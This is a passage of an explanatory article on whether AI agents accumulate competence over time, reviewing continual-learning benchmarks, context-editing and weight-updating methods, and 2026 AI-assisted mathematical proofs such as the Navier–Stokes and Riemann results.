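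This is a better test of whether an agent can build on an idea than asking it to recall an address. It is still easier than real research, because the sequence's designers made sure the earlier work would fit. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) proposes a more open-ended version for machine-learning research. It measures whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it explores and how good its final solution is.

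Results on other benchmarks are mixed. In *ContinualSkillBench*, agents work through 100 connected tasks in each of five subjects. Doing the tasks in order generally helps, though how much varies widely by model and subject. *Continual Learning Bench* found that simply keeping earlier work in the context window worked better than dedicated memory systems.

The October survey suggests measuring how much of a gain survives. Let $\Delta_0$ be an agent's advantage over an identical agent without the experience, measured immediately, and let $\Delta(d,m)$ be its advantage after a delay $d$ and $m$ other experiences. The retained share is

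$$R = \frac{\Delta(d,m)}{\Delta_0}.$$

Suppose experience raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 70%. After a month of other work, the agent succeeds 55% of the time, while the same agent without the experience still succeeds 50% of the time. The retained share of the gain is then $5/20$, or 25%, even if every note is still in the file.

Fox and colleagues tested agents over a longer period in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game where death is permanent. Each agent played five games in a row and could keep its log throughout. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would win. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, although the scores were much closer after the first game. The agent clearly benefited from its earlier games. But all five games used the same random seed, so part of the benefit may have come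 from remembering the dungeon's layout, which wouldn't help in a different dungeon.

### Letting the model edit its own context

In all these systems, the model has to read its notes afresh each time, which is Byrnes's main objection to notes as a substitute for learning. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, don't remove that limitation, but they let the model decide what it will reread. Normally, if $c_t$ is the context at turn $t$ and $f(c_t)$ is the model's output, the next context is

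$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f(c_t),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new text to the end. In a context language model, the output can replace the context itself, so $c_{t+1} = f(c_t)$. Shao and colleagues do this by copying the context into a file that the model can edit with ordinary computer commands. On the next turn, the model reads the edited file.

This lets the model keep something like a notebook. On one mathematical problem, it edited a scoreboard of its helper agents 163 times and kept its context to only 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. On another, it recorded dead ends and ideas it had not yet tried. It could also write a small program to clear out old search results and reuse it.

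If the model edits something near the beginning of its context, the usual software has to recompute the key-value cache for everything after it. Shao and colleagues counted this extra work and still found that the system reduced total computation. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research tasks, the system had 11.4% higher accuracy than the best alternative with 21.5% less computation. On ten programming tasks that each ran for 12 hours, it scored 5% higher than a system that summarised its context, with 59% less computation. On a 24-hour task in which a group of agents tried to speed up six connected software projects, it achieved a 65% greater improvement with the same amount of computation.

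Systems that edit their own context lost nearly all their advantage in accuracy over summarising systems when Shao and colleagues trained both kinds. Reinforcement learning raised the score of an editing system with 9 billion weights from 28.8% to 42.5% on BrowseComp-Plus. A summarising system with the same training came within 0.4 points of that score, although the editing system used 38.8% less computation. Many of the comparisons also limited the context to 32,000 tokens, which makes managing the context well more valuable than it would be with a window of a million tokens.

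One of Shao and colleagues' methods for saving computation keeps the cached results for the text that follows a deleted passage, even though the model computed them when the passage was still there. Some information from the passage can therefore persist in the cache. They suggest that this sometimes helps, but it could presumably also preserve the influence of a mistake that the model tried to delete.

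### Two scores for the same model

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is not tailored to any company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are for the same model, so the difference does not show improvement over time.

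It also doesn't mean that Astra failed more than a third of the levels with the Standard harness. As Fox and colleagues explain, the benchmark rewards efficiency. If an agent clears a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, its score on that level is

$$S = \min\!\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2},\ 1.15\right).$$

Later levels count for more, and an agent must clear every level of a game to earn full marks. An agent that cleared every level but always needed 26% more actions than the baseline would score $1/1.26^2 \approx 63\%$. Astra's lower score could therefore reflect failed levels, wasted actions or both. An agent with poor memory can easily waste actions, because it has to repeat an experiment if it loses the result.

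Memory is a plausible explanation for much of the gap. When Fox and colleagues added a log to otherwise similar agents, scores rose by 16 to 21 points across three models. The two Astra scores don't isolate memory this way, so measuring its contribution would require switching off OpenAI's features one at a time.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard score would give Astra credit for its harness. Other models also do extremely well with harnesses that suit them. Claude Opus 5 scored between 96.9% and 99.95% in Wu and colleagues' three runs, but those runs used the public games, which newer models may have seen in training.

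The higher score is more relevant to whether a whole AI system can sustain an idea, since people are allowed to use notebooks too. It suggests that a frozen model with good context management can discover unfamiliar rules and use them efficiently for the length of a game. But agents can't carry information between games under the official rules, so even a score of 99.9% is no evidence that what an agent learns in one game will help it in the next.

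## Which methods accumulate competence when tested side by side?

A score of 99.9% on a set of games shows how well a system plays. To find out how much it learned along the way, testers have to run the same system without its earlier experience and compare the results.

Suppose a strong model scores 80 out of 100 on a series of related tasks when testers wipe its memory after each one, and 82 when it keeps its experience. A weaker model scores 40 without experience and 60 with it. The strong model scores higher in both conditions, but experience raises its score by only 2 points, compared with 20 for the weaker model.

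In *Continual Learning Bench*, Parth Asawa and colleagues call this difference the gain. Their tasks use different scoring scales, so they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score with or without experience and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The strong model's normalised gain is $2/20 = 10\%$ and the weaker model's is $20/60 \approx 33\%$. The division can also flatter a strong model, because going from 90 to 95 counts as 50%. And a system can have a large gain just because it starts badly, so Asawa recommends looking at gain, total score and cost together.

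### Tasks in which experience should help

Like AGENTCL, *Continual Learning Bench* uses related tasks, so that earlier work can help with later work. Its 301 tasks are divided into six series, each with hidden regularities that an agent can discover only through experience.

In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher for using fewer. Once it has learned that electronics prices are in cents, it shouldn't have to find out again. Halfway through, the database's owners supposedly reorganise it, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong. The other series involve fixing a software project, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival, forecasting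 furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits.

These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, which compresses long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
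| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Everything stays in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Everything stays in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| The model's own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE, an evolving written playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| The model's own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

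Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepad and for ACE, but Mem0 gained as much as plain context did with the same model. On the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard in November 2026, Mem0 was ahead of plain context, 22.4% to 18.9%, and the gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad had doubled to 15.6%. A safer conclusion is that elaborate memory systems have not shown a clear advantage.

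Stronger models did not reliably learn more. With everything kept in the context window, Google's small, cheap Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. Sonnet also gained more than Opus, although their confidence intervals overlap.

Even the best system learned on only about half of the series. It gained clearly on sales forecasting and radio signals. It also gained on the database, partly because the version without memory often scored zero. On the software project, poker and the patient studies, its scores with and without experience were nearly the same. The software series is closest to Patel's complaint that models cannot learn on the job, since a new employee would soon know where everything in the project was.

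### Holding on to a mistaken belief

Asawa and colleagues separately measured the gain on the first task after each change in the environment, to see whether learning carried over. GPT-5.4 with everything in context and ACE both showed almost no gain, so most of what they had learned helped only until conditions changed. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most across changes but was slower to take in new information.

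Agents often kept an early belief despite evidence against it. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa says models struggled to revise what they knew about the database even when the testers told them it had changed. In a patient study, an agent with a notepad dismissed useful data because it supposedly came from a different study, but Asawa says in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026) that the data did apply.

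Agents also failed in the opposite way. One agent overestimated furniture sales, then lowered its forecast too far, then went back to the first forecast instead of trying something in between. It had seen both results, so a better memory store would not have helped unless it also combined them.

Anthropic's newer Fable models may do better. Asawa told Snorkel AI that Anthropic had tested Fable on the benchmark, letting the model manage its own memory, and that it outperformed systems using Opus or Sonnet. He gave no figures, and Fable was not among the 12 systems on the November leaderboard. It is therefore unclear how much of its lead came from learning rather than from starting out stronger.

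Anthropic did measure improvement in another test. When it launched Fable 5, it reported that access to saved notes improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The announcement doesn't give the scores behind this ratio, so the improvement could be large or small. Fable also reached the final act three times more often, but that could just mean it is a better player.

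### Adding methods that change the weights

*Continual Learning Bench* has so far tested only systems whose weights stay fixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) puts methods that change the weights through the same tests as methods that change the text a model reads. In most of its experiments, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, goes through a series of training stages. Most of the methods carry what they have changed into the next stage, but Cartridges trains a new component each time:

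| Method | How it learns |
|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best |
| ACE | Adds, keeps or deletes entries in a written playbook |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | Trains the weights on correct answers |
| SDFT (self-distillation) | Does the same while pulling the model towards its own earlier behaviour |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | Strengthens answers that score better than the model's other attempts |
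| SDPO | As used here, trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
| Cartridges | Leaves the weights alone and trains a compact key-value cache to stand in for the material |
| In-place TTT (test-time training) | Adjusts some weights while reading an input, then resets them |

After every stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages. Let $a_i(k)$ be its score on stage $k$ after training on stage $i$, with $i = 0$ meaning before any training. If there are $K$ stages, stage $k$ contributes

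$$b_k = a_K(k) - a_k(k) \quad \text{and} \quad f_k = a_{k-1}(k) - a_0(k).$$

Backward transfer is the average of $b_k$ over every stage except the last, and forward transfer is the average of $f_k$ over every stage except the first.

If a model scores 70% on finance just after studying it and 45% after then studying biology, finance contributes $-25$ points to backward transfer. If studying finance raises the model's biology score from 30% to 36% before it has studied any biology, biology contributes $+6$ points to forward transfer. Forward transfer is closer to building on an idea, because it measures whether earlier learning prepares the model for something it has not yet studied.

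### Each kind of change favours a different method

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA improved its finance performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished all three subjects at or above the model's original level, probably because it pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, which protects what the model already does well. GEPA uses one set of instructions for everything, so it may rewrite the parts that helped with finance.

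Some of the apparent forgetting may be a formatting problem. Each subject required a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model that could still solve finance problems but answered them in the biology format would appear to have forgotten finance.

The next experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to give up its old answers while keeping its other knowledge. GEPA did best on the changed facts, since it could write them directly into the instructions, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (a perfect score is 1). SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 percentage points without a similar drop on the unchanged ones.

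The damage from SDFT probably came from the test material, since many Wikipedia edits only change the wording or reorder a list. In a better test, the researchers kept only real changes of fact and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. The reinforcement learning methods, SDPO and GRPO, did slightly better than the untrained model on the last set of changes, scoring about 0.22 compared with 0.17.

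SDFT's failure here is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' success in teaching a model about natural disasters by self-distillation, because their facts were new and did not replace old ones. In addition, the version tested here uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which would tend to preserve old answers.

GRPO's small improvement is also understandable. The model answers each question eight times, and attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

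$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores. Training strengthens attempts with a positive advantage, so the model learns nothing when all eight are equally wrong. A model that gives the new answer 2% of the time will get it at least once in eight independent attempts only $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$ of the time.

In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's shares would rise over the next 30 days. Any pattern is weak, so the model has to combine evidence from many reports. GRPO did badly because it rewards correct predictions, which are often just luck. GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while the untrained model was right about half the time.

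That 62% is weaker evidence than it looks. The last test on a later year can use only the 2020 reports, and the test set had 50 of them. That makes 31 correct answers, and coin tosses would get at least that many right about 6% of the time. If most shares moved in the same direction that year, always giving the same answer could also beat 50%.

In the last experiment, which most resembles ordinary work, agents used a copy of Gmail. An agent might have to create a label, rename it and apply it to an email. Qwen-32B, a larger model, completed 32.4% of three-step chains without ACE and 46.5% with it. Qwen-8B completed no chain longer than one step at first. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

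The researchers attribute the decline to the growing amount of earlier activity the agent has to track. But an agent that completed each step 75% of the time would complete about 42% of three-step chains, 24% of five-step chains and 6% of ten-step chains. So the decline is about what one would expect even if later steps were no harder than earlier ones. The fine-tuned model learned from another agent's experience, so its improvement doesn't show that it can learn from its own.

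*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that continual learning is not a single ability. The experiments support this, but they don't establish which method is best for each purpose. The main comparison used one small model without written reasoning. Each stage had about 500 training examples, so the four methods that train all the weights made only about 16 updates per stage. A larger model or longer training could change how the methods rank.

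### Using new information without a reminder

O'Neill and colleagues found that models could recite invented facts that they could not use. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests for this problem in more realistic settings. An automated pipeline builds questions from news events, changes to open-source software, and histories of individual users' preferences. Researchers can rerun the pipeline on new material to keep testing models on things that happened after their training.

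The questions cover six abilities. Suppose the developers of a software library rename a function called "load" to "read" (an invented example):

| Ability | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Give the new name |
| Temporal update | Stop recommending the old name |
| Referential resolution | Understand "the function that replaced load" |
| Composition | Use the new function in a program with others it already knows |
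| Implicit relevance | Fix an old program when nobody mentions the renaming |
| Boundary awareness | Admit that it doesn't know whether another function has changed |

Implicit relevance most resembles the case of the student who recognised a matrix in a problem about birds, because the system has to notice for itself that what it learned applies. In the tests, both methods that retrieve stored text and methods that train the model showed systematic failures. This suggests that moving information between notes and weights does not by itself make a system use it well.

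### Why the results seem to disagree

All three studies found that current systems learn something from new material, but unreliably, and that outdated beliefs are a particular problem. The studies seem to disagree about whether the weights need to change. Asawa and colleagues got their best results from frozen models, while *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that changing only the prompt is insufficient in most of its experiments.

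The two conclusions are compatible because the studies compared different sets of methods. The first did not test weight updates, and the second did not test simply keeping everything in the context window. Both tested ACE, which did poorly in the first and had mixed results in the second. These results don't show whether a strong model with a full record of its experience would learn more than the same model with updated weights.

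The best approach might combine the two. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* describes the hypothesis that a model could limit its weight changes to those relevant to the current task if it can tell from context which task it is doing.

### Following a system over time

An average gain doesn't show whether a system kept learning. Suppose one system makes an early discovery that adds 10 points to its score on every later task, while another gains nothing at first and improves steadily until it gains 20 points on the last task. Both average about 10 points, but only the second is still accumulating competence at the end.

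*Continual Learning Bench* shows both patterns. On sales forecasting, the best system improved by the third task and then stayed at about the same level. On radio signals, it kept improving over 90 scans as it added channels to its map. This is real accumulation, but adding channels doesn't require new concepts, so it is much easier than using an understanding of matrices to learn about eigenvectors.

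Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that safety testing should also follow a system over time. Two copies of the same system can develop differently with different users, even if their weights never change, because their saved notes differ. For example, a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. Retesting every copy after every change would be impractical, so they propose letting systems learn in simulated settings before release to see how they might develop, then using monitors to predict how each copy will change. They acknowledge that such predictions may face fundamental obstacles, as they do in other dynamical systems such as the weather.

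Tests of learning will also need to last much longer. The stages in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* cover up to six years of company reports, but the model trained for no more than an hour on each. The series in *Continual Learning Bench* range from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker, which two people could play in an evening. The benchmark's human baselines were still unfinished in November 2026, so nobody yet knows how a 25% gain compares with what a person would learn from the same tasks.

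Asawa acknowledges that short tests may also favour the context window, because the whole history is small enough for a model to use directly. People keep learning through hundreds or thousands of tasks, and he plans longer series to find out whether models can do the same. He expects methods that update the weights to do better in the long run, although he thinks few existing ones are ready for realistic tasks.

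## Have AI systems formed new concepts and built further results on them?

In the tests so far, somebody already knew what there was to learn. But nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, and finding it may take a concept that doesn't exist yet. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026, and mathematicians can now search those proofs for new concepts.

In the March 2026 podcast interview *Terence Tao*, Patel asked the mathematician whether a model understands more mathematics after solving a problem. Tao said no, because in a new session the model has no memory of what it did and no new skills to use on related problems. At most, he said, its work becomes a tiny part of the next model's training data.

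Tao compared AI systems to jumping robots in a dark mountain range. They jump higher than any person, so they get to the top of some low cliffs that people have missed, but otherwise they fall. They can't "reach some handhold, stay there" and jump again. Two people working on a problem often start with a plan that fails, change it, and gradually map out what works. Tao had seen AI systems imitate this only a little.

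Much of his evidence came from the Erdős problems, a website's collection of about 1,100 questions from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. By March, AI had helped to solve around 50 of them. Hardly anyone had written about most of those 50, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. When researchers tried AI systems on the problems systematically, the success rate was only 1% or 2% per problem. At that rate, someone who tries 600 problems can expect to announce about 6 to 12 solutions, and the public will hear little about the failures.

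Tao said that in papers in the top journals, existing methods usually solve about 80% of the problem, and the mathematicians have to invent a technique for the rest. He found AI systems very good at trying existing methods, but he had not yet seen them invent the technique needed to finish.

Solving a problem with known tools is therefore different from inventing a concept, and inventing a concept is different from reusing it in later work. Cayley's 1858 paper on matrices contains both an invention and its reuse. He treated a grid of numbers as a single object that one can add and multiply, and then stated a theorem about such objects. For a matrix $A$ with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, it says

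$$A^2 - (a+d)A + (ad-bc)I = 0,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For the migrating birds, this becomes $A^2 - 1.7A + 0.7I = 0$. A student who works out next year's birds is solving a problem with a known tool. Cayley had to invent the matrix before he could even state his theorem.

### Solving more problems

AI systems have clearly become better at solving problems since March. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Tao said that progress on the Erdős problems had stalled and then picked up again, and that the new model was a big factor. Between 600 and 700 of the problems were still open.

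The success rate on the remaining problems is still low. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open problems (3%) in the FrontierMath Erdős test with a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 (7%) across all attempts. These problems are probably harder on average than the ones in the earlier sweeps, because people and AI systems had already solved many of the easy ones.

OpenAI has reported much more impressive results on problems it chose itself. In August, it published ten, including solutions to two Erdős problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its system produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Each result reportedly cost less than $2,000 in computation. But Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about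 AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October, it disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. This isn't comparable with Tao's 1% or 2%, because the problems were different and OpenAI published only what it considered significant.

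The results claimed in OpenAI's AI-written math papers include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group said the manuscripts included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it did not endorse the findings.

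Errors came to light almost immediately. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related manuscripts. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

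Even if many of the other proofs are wrong, the model has solved far more problems than the systems Tao described in March. But a correct answer to an old question doesn't necessarily contain a new concept.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

One place to look for a concept is the proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves:

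$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars to anyone who settles whether the motion always stays smooth. One way to settle it is to find a flow that starts smoothly, is subject only to a smooth force, and still reaches infinite speed in a finite time.

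The difficulty is finding a flow that speeds up without limit while the force driving it stays smooth. If the force could be anything, one could write down such a flow and rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that, for the force to stay smooth, the terms describing the motion must become very large yet cancel precisely. The paper's solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks.

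Much of the strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They build a flow from an infinite series of layers that are each well behaved but together produce an infinite speed.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that layer $n$ adds a speed of $2^n$ and starts at time $1 - 2^{-n}$. Each layer adds a finite speed, but infinitely many start before time 1, so the total speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

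Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this method work only with forces that were not smooth enough for the prize. AI seems to have added the step of getting a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two mathematicians were the heroes of the story.

AI therefore seems to have supplied the part that existing methods could not solve, which Tao had not seen it do in March. That part may have needed a new concept, or just a very skilful use of old ones. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians weren't learning much from the solution. Campante writes in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that Tao had told the New York Times how hard the solution was to understand.

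There was also a dispute over where OpenAI's system got its ideas. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to solve closely related problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that they saw any of it before it was published, and says the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

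### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In the March interview, Tao gave a reason to expect more from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to values of $s$ where the sum itself has no finite total. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, $\zeta(s)$ is zero only when the real part of the complex number $s$ is exactly ½. These zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its usual estimate. Tao said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two existing areas.

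On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof he had worked on with Anthropic's Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians said that several separate checking programs had accepted every step.

Those programs confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which should be far easier than reading the proof because the hypothesis is short. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* says that nobody outside the team had yet reported making this check. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

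Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. He is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and warned that his summary of them might make no sense.

If Tao was right about what a proof would need, this one contains something new, and Claude probably contributed some of it. But Tao may have been wrong, and Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof without AI. If his proof is correct, comparing the two could help show which ideas are essential.

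### How to recognise a new concept

Mathematicians often cannot tell which parts of an AI-written proof are new. In his Stanford talk, Tao described a ten-page proof, by Liam Price and a GPT model, that solved an Erdős problem. One of its key lemmas was Mertens's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about prime numbers. The AI-written text proved the theorem without naming it, where a human author would have just cited it by name, so the lemma looked like a central part of the new work.

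Missing citations also make it hard to judge whether an idea is original. Tao says that AI-written proofs may use ideas from papers they don't cite. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported similar complaints from mathematicians after OpenAI's August release. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature can produce an idea that is new to its readers but has already been published. Originality would be easier to judge in a model like talkie, which was trained only on old text, if it were good enough at mathematics.

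People could also overlook a new concept. Patel asked Tao how anyone would recognise an idea as important as Descartes's coordinates in a long computer proof, where it might look like just another function. Tao answered that Lean lets people study each lemma separately, and that they can also remove parts of a proof to see whether it still works, which would help them find the steps that matter.

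Even then, it may take years to learn whether an idea is a useful concept. Claude Shannon's "bit" became important because engineers and scientists found uses for it in many fields. Tao thinks one can't judge an idea in isolation, since its value depends partly on what other people later do with it. The proofs from autumn 2026 are too recent to judge in this way.

Some of the work is hard to follow because of how it is written. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor.

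Tao divides mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting means extracting the main ideas and connecting them with what people already know. AI has made generating and verifying much faster, but digesting still takes people as long as before. He judges success by whether someone can give a talk about the proof and answer questions. The number theorist Frank Calegari took a similar view of the Riemann proof and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

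That work may attract fewer people than it should. Mathematicians mostly reward whoever solves a problem first, so they have less reason to spend months on one that already has a solution. On 9 September, Willison quoted Tao's warning that even a rumour can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original project has reached its full potential. Some concepts that people would have found along the way may never appear, or may go unnoticed in a proof that nobody reads closely.

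Outside mathematics, usually no program can certify an answer. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported on agents that worked on unpublished research questions about AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that carrying out experiments is easier for agents than producing research that experts accept.

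In biology, Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, the AI may well have made a useful contribution, but its contribution is hard to separate from the ideas people gave it.

### Building on earlier results

The Navier–Stokes project is better evidence that AI systems can build on their own earlier results. OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The agents showed that a fluid obeying those equations can also reach infinite speed, even with no outside force. OpenAI then gave this result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

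It also encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches. Later, it used its programming tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts. It involved around 10,000 agents, and the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started.

The Euler result was what Tao calls a handhold, and the agents built on it. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, far too many for one context window. If 10,000 agents wrote equal shares, each produced 13 million tokens, several times what a window of one or two million can hold. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the project. Since the new version had different weights, whatever the agents carried across the switch must have been mostly in text.

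However, people made some of the most important decisions. OpenAI's staff saw the Euler result, concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, and moved agents to it from other problems. The effort lasted only a few days. The system used its earlier results, but this does not show that it would have recognised their importance without help or returned to them months later.

The October manuscripts are weaker evidence of the same ability. A family can include consequences of its main result, so at least some of the work builds on other work in the collection. The sign error that forced OpenAI to withdraw one manuscript also affected two related ones. Those two may have relied on the withdrawn manuscript's conclusion, or they may just have used the same faulty argument.

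There is no clear example yet of the model defining a concept in one family and needing it in another. OpenAI produced most of the results with one fixed procedure, and three hours per result leaves little time for a long chain of ideas. A better test would let a model keep its definitions and measure whether they make later problems easier.

Joint work by people and AI has lasted longer. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year before they had a verified proof about the Euler equations in August. In November, they announced that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed without any outside force, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. Nobody outside the team had reported checking that the formal statement matched the real problem, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. The two mathematicians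 could remember what they had learned from one session to the next, even if the models could not.

### A program that kept its own concepts

A much simpler program formed and reused concepts years earlier. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, solves small tasks by writing programs. It starts with a few basic operations and searches for combinations of them that give the right results. Then it looks for pieces shared by many of its solutions and turns the most useful ones into new operations.

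To decide which pieces to keep, it tries to make the following total small:

$$\text{length of the library} + \text{length of all the solutions written with it}.$$

Suppose six solutions contain the same 10-symbol piece of code, for a total of 60 symbols. If DreamCoder stores the piece once and gives it a one-symbol name, the stored copy and the six uses of its name take up $10 + 6 = 16$ symbols. The named piece becomes a new operation, which also shortens later searches because DreamCoder can use it in a single step. DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which operations will help with each new task.

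Later concepts can contain earlier ones. While learning to process lists of numbers, DreamCoder formed an operation that finds the largest number, then used it to build another that finds the $n$th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on. With only the original operations, the same program would have been far too long to find by searching. DreamCoder also built vector operations and used them to express some laws of physics.

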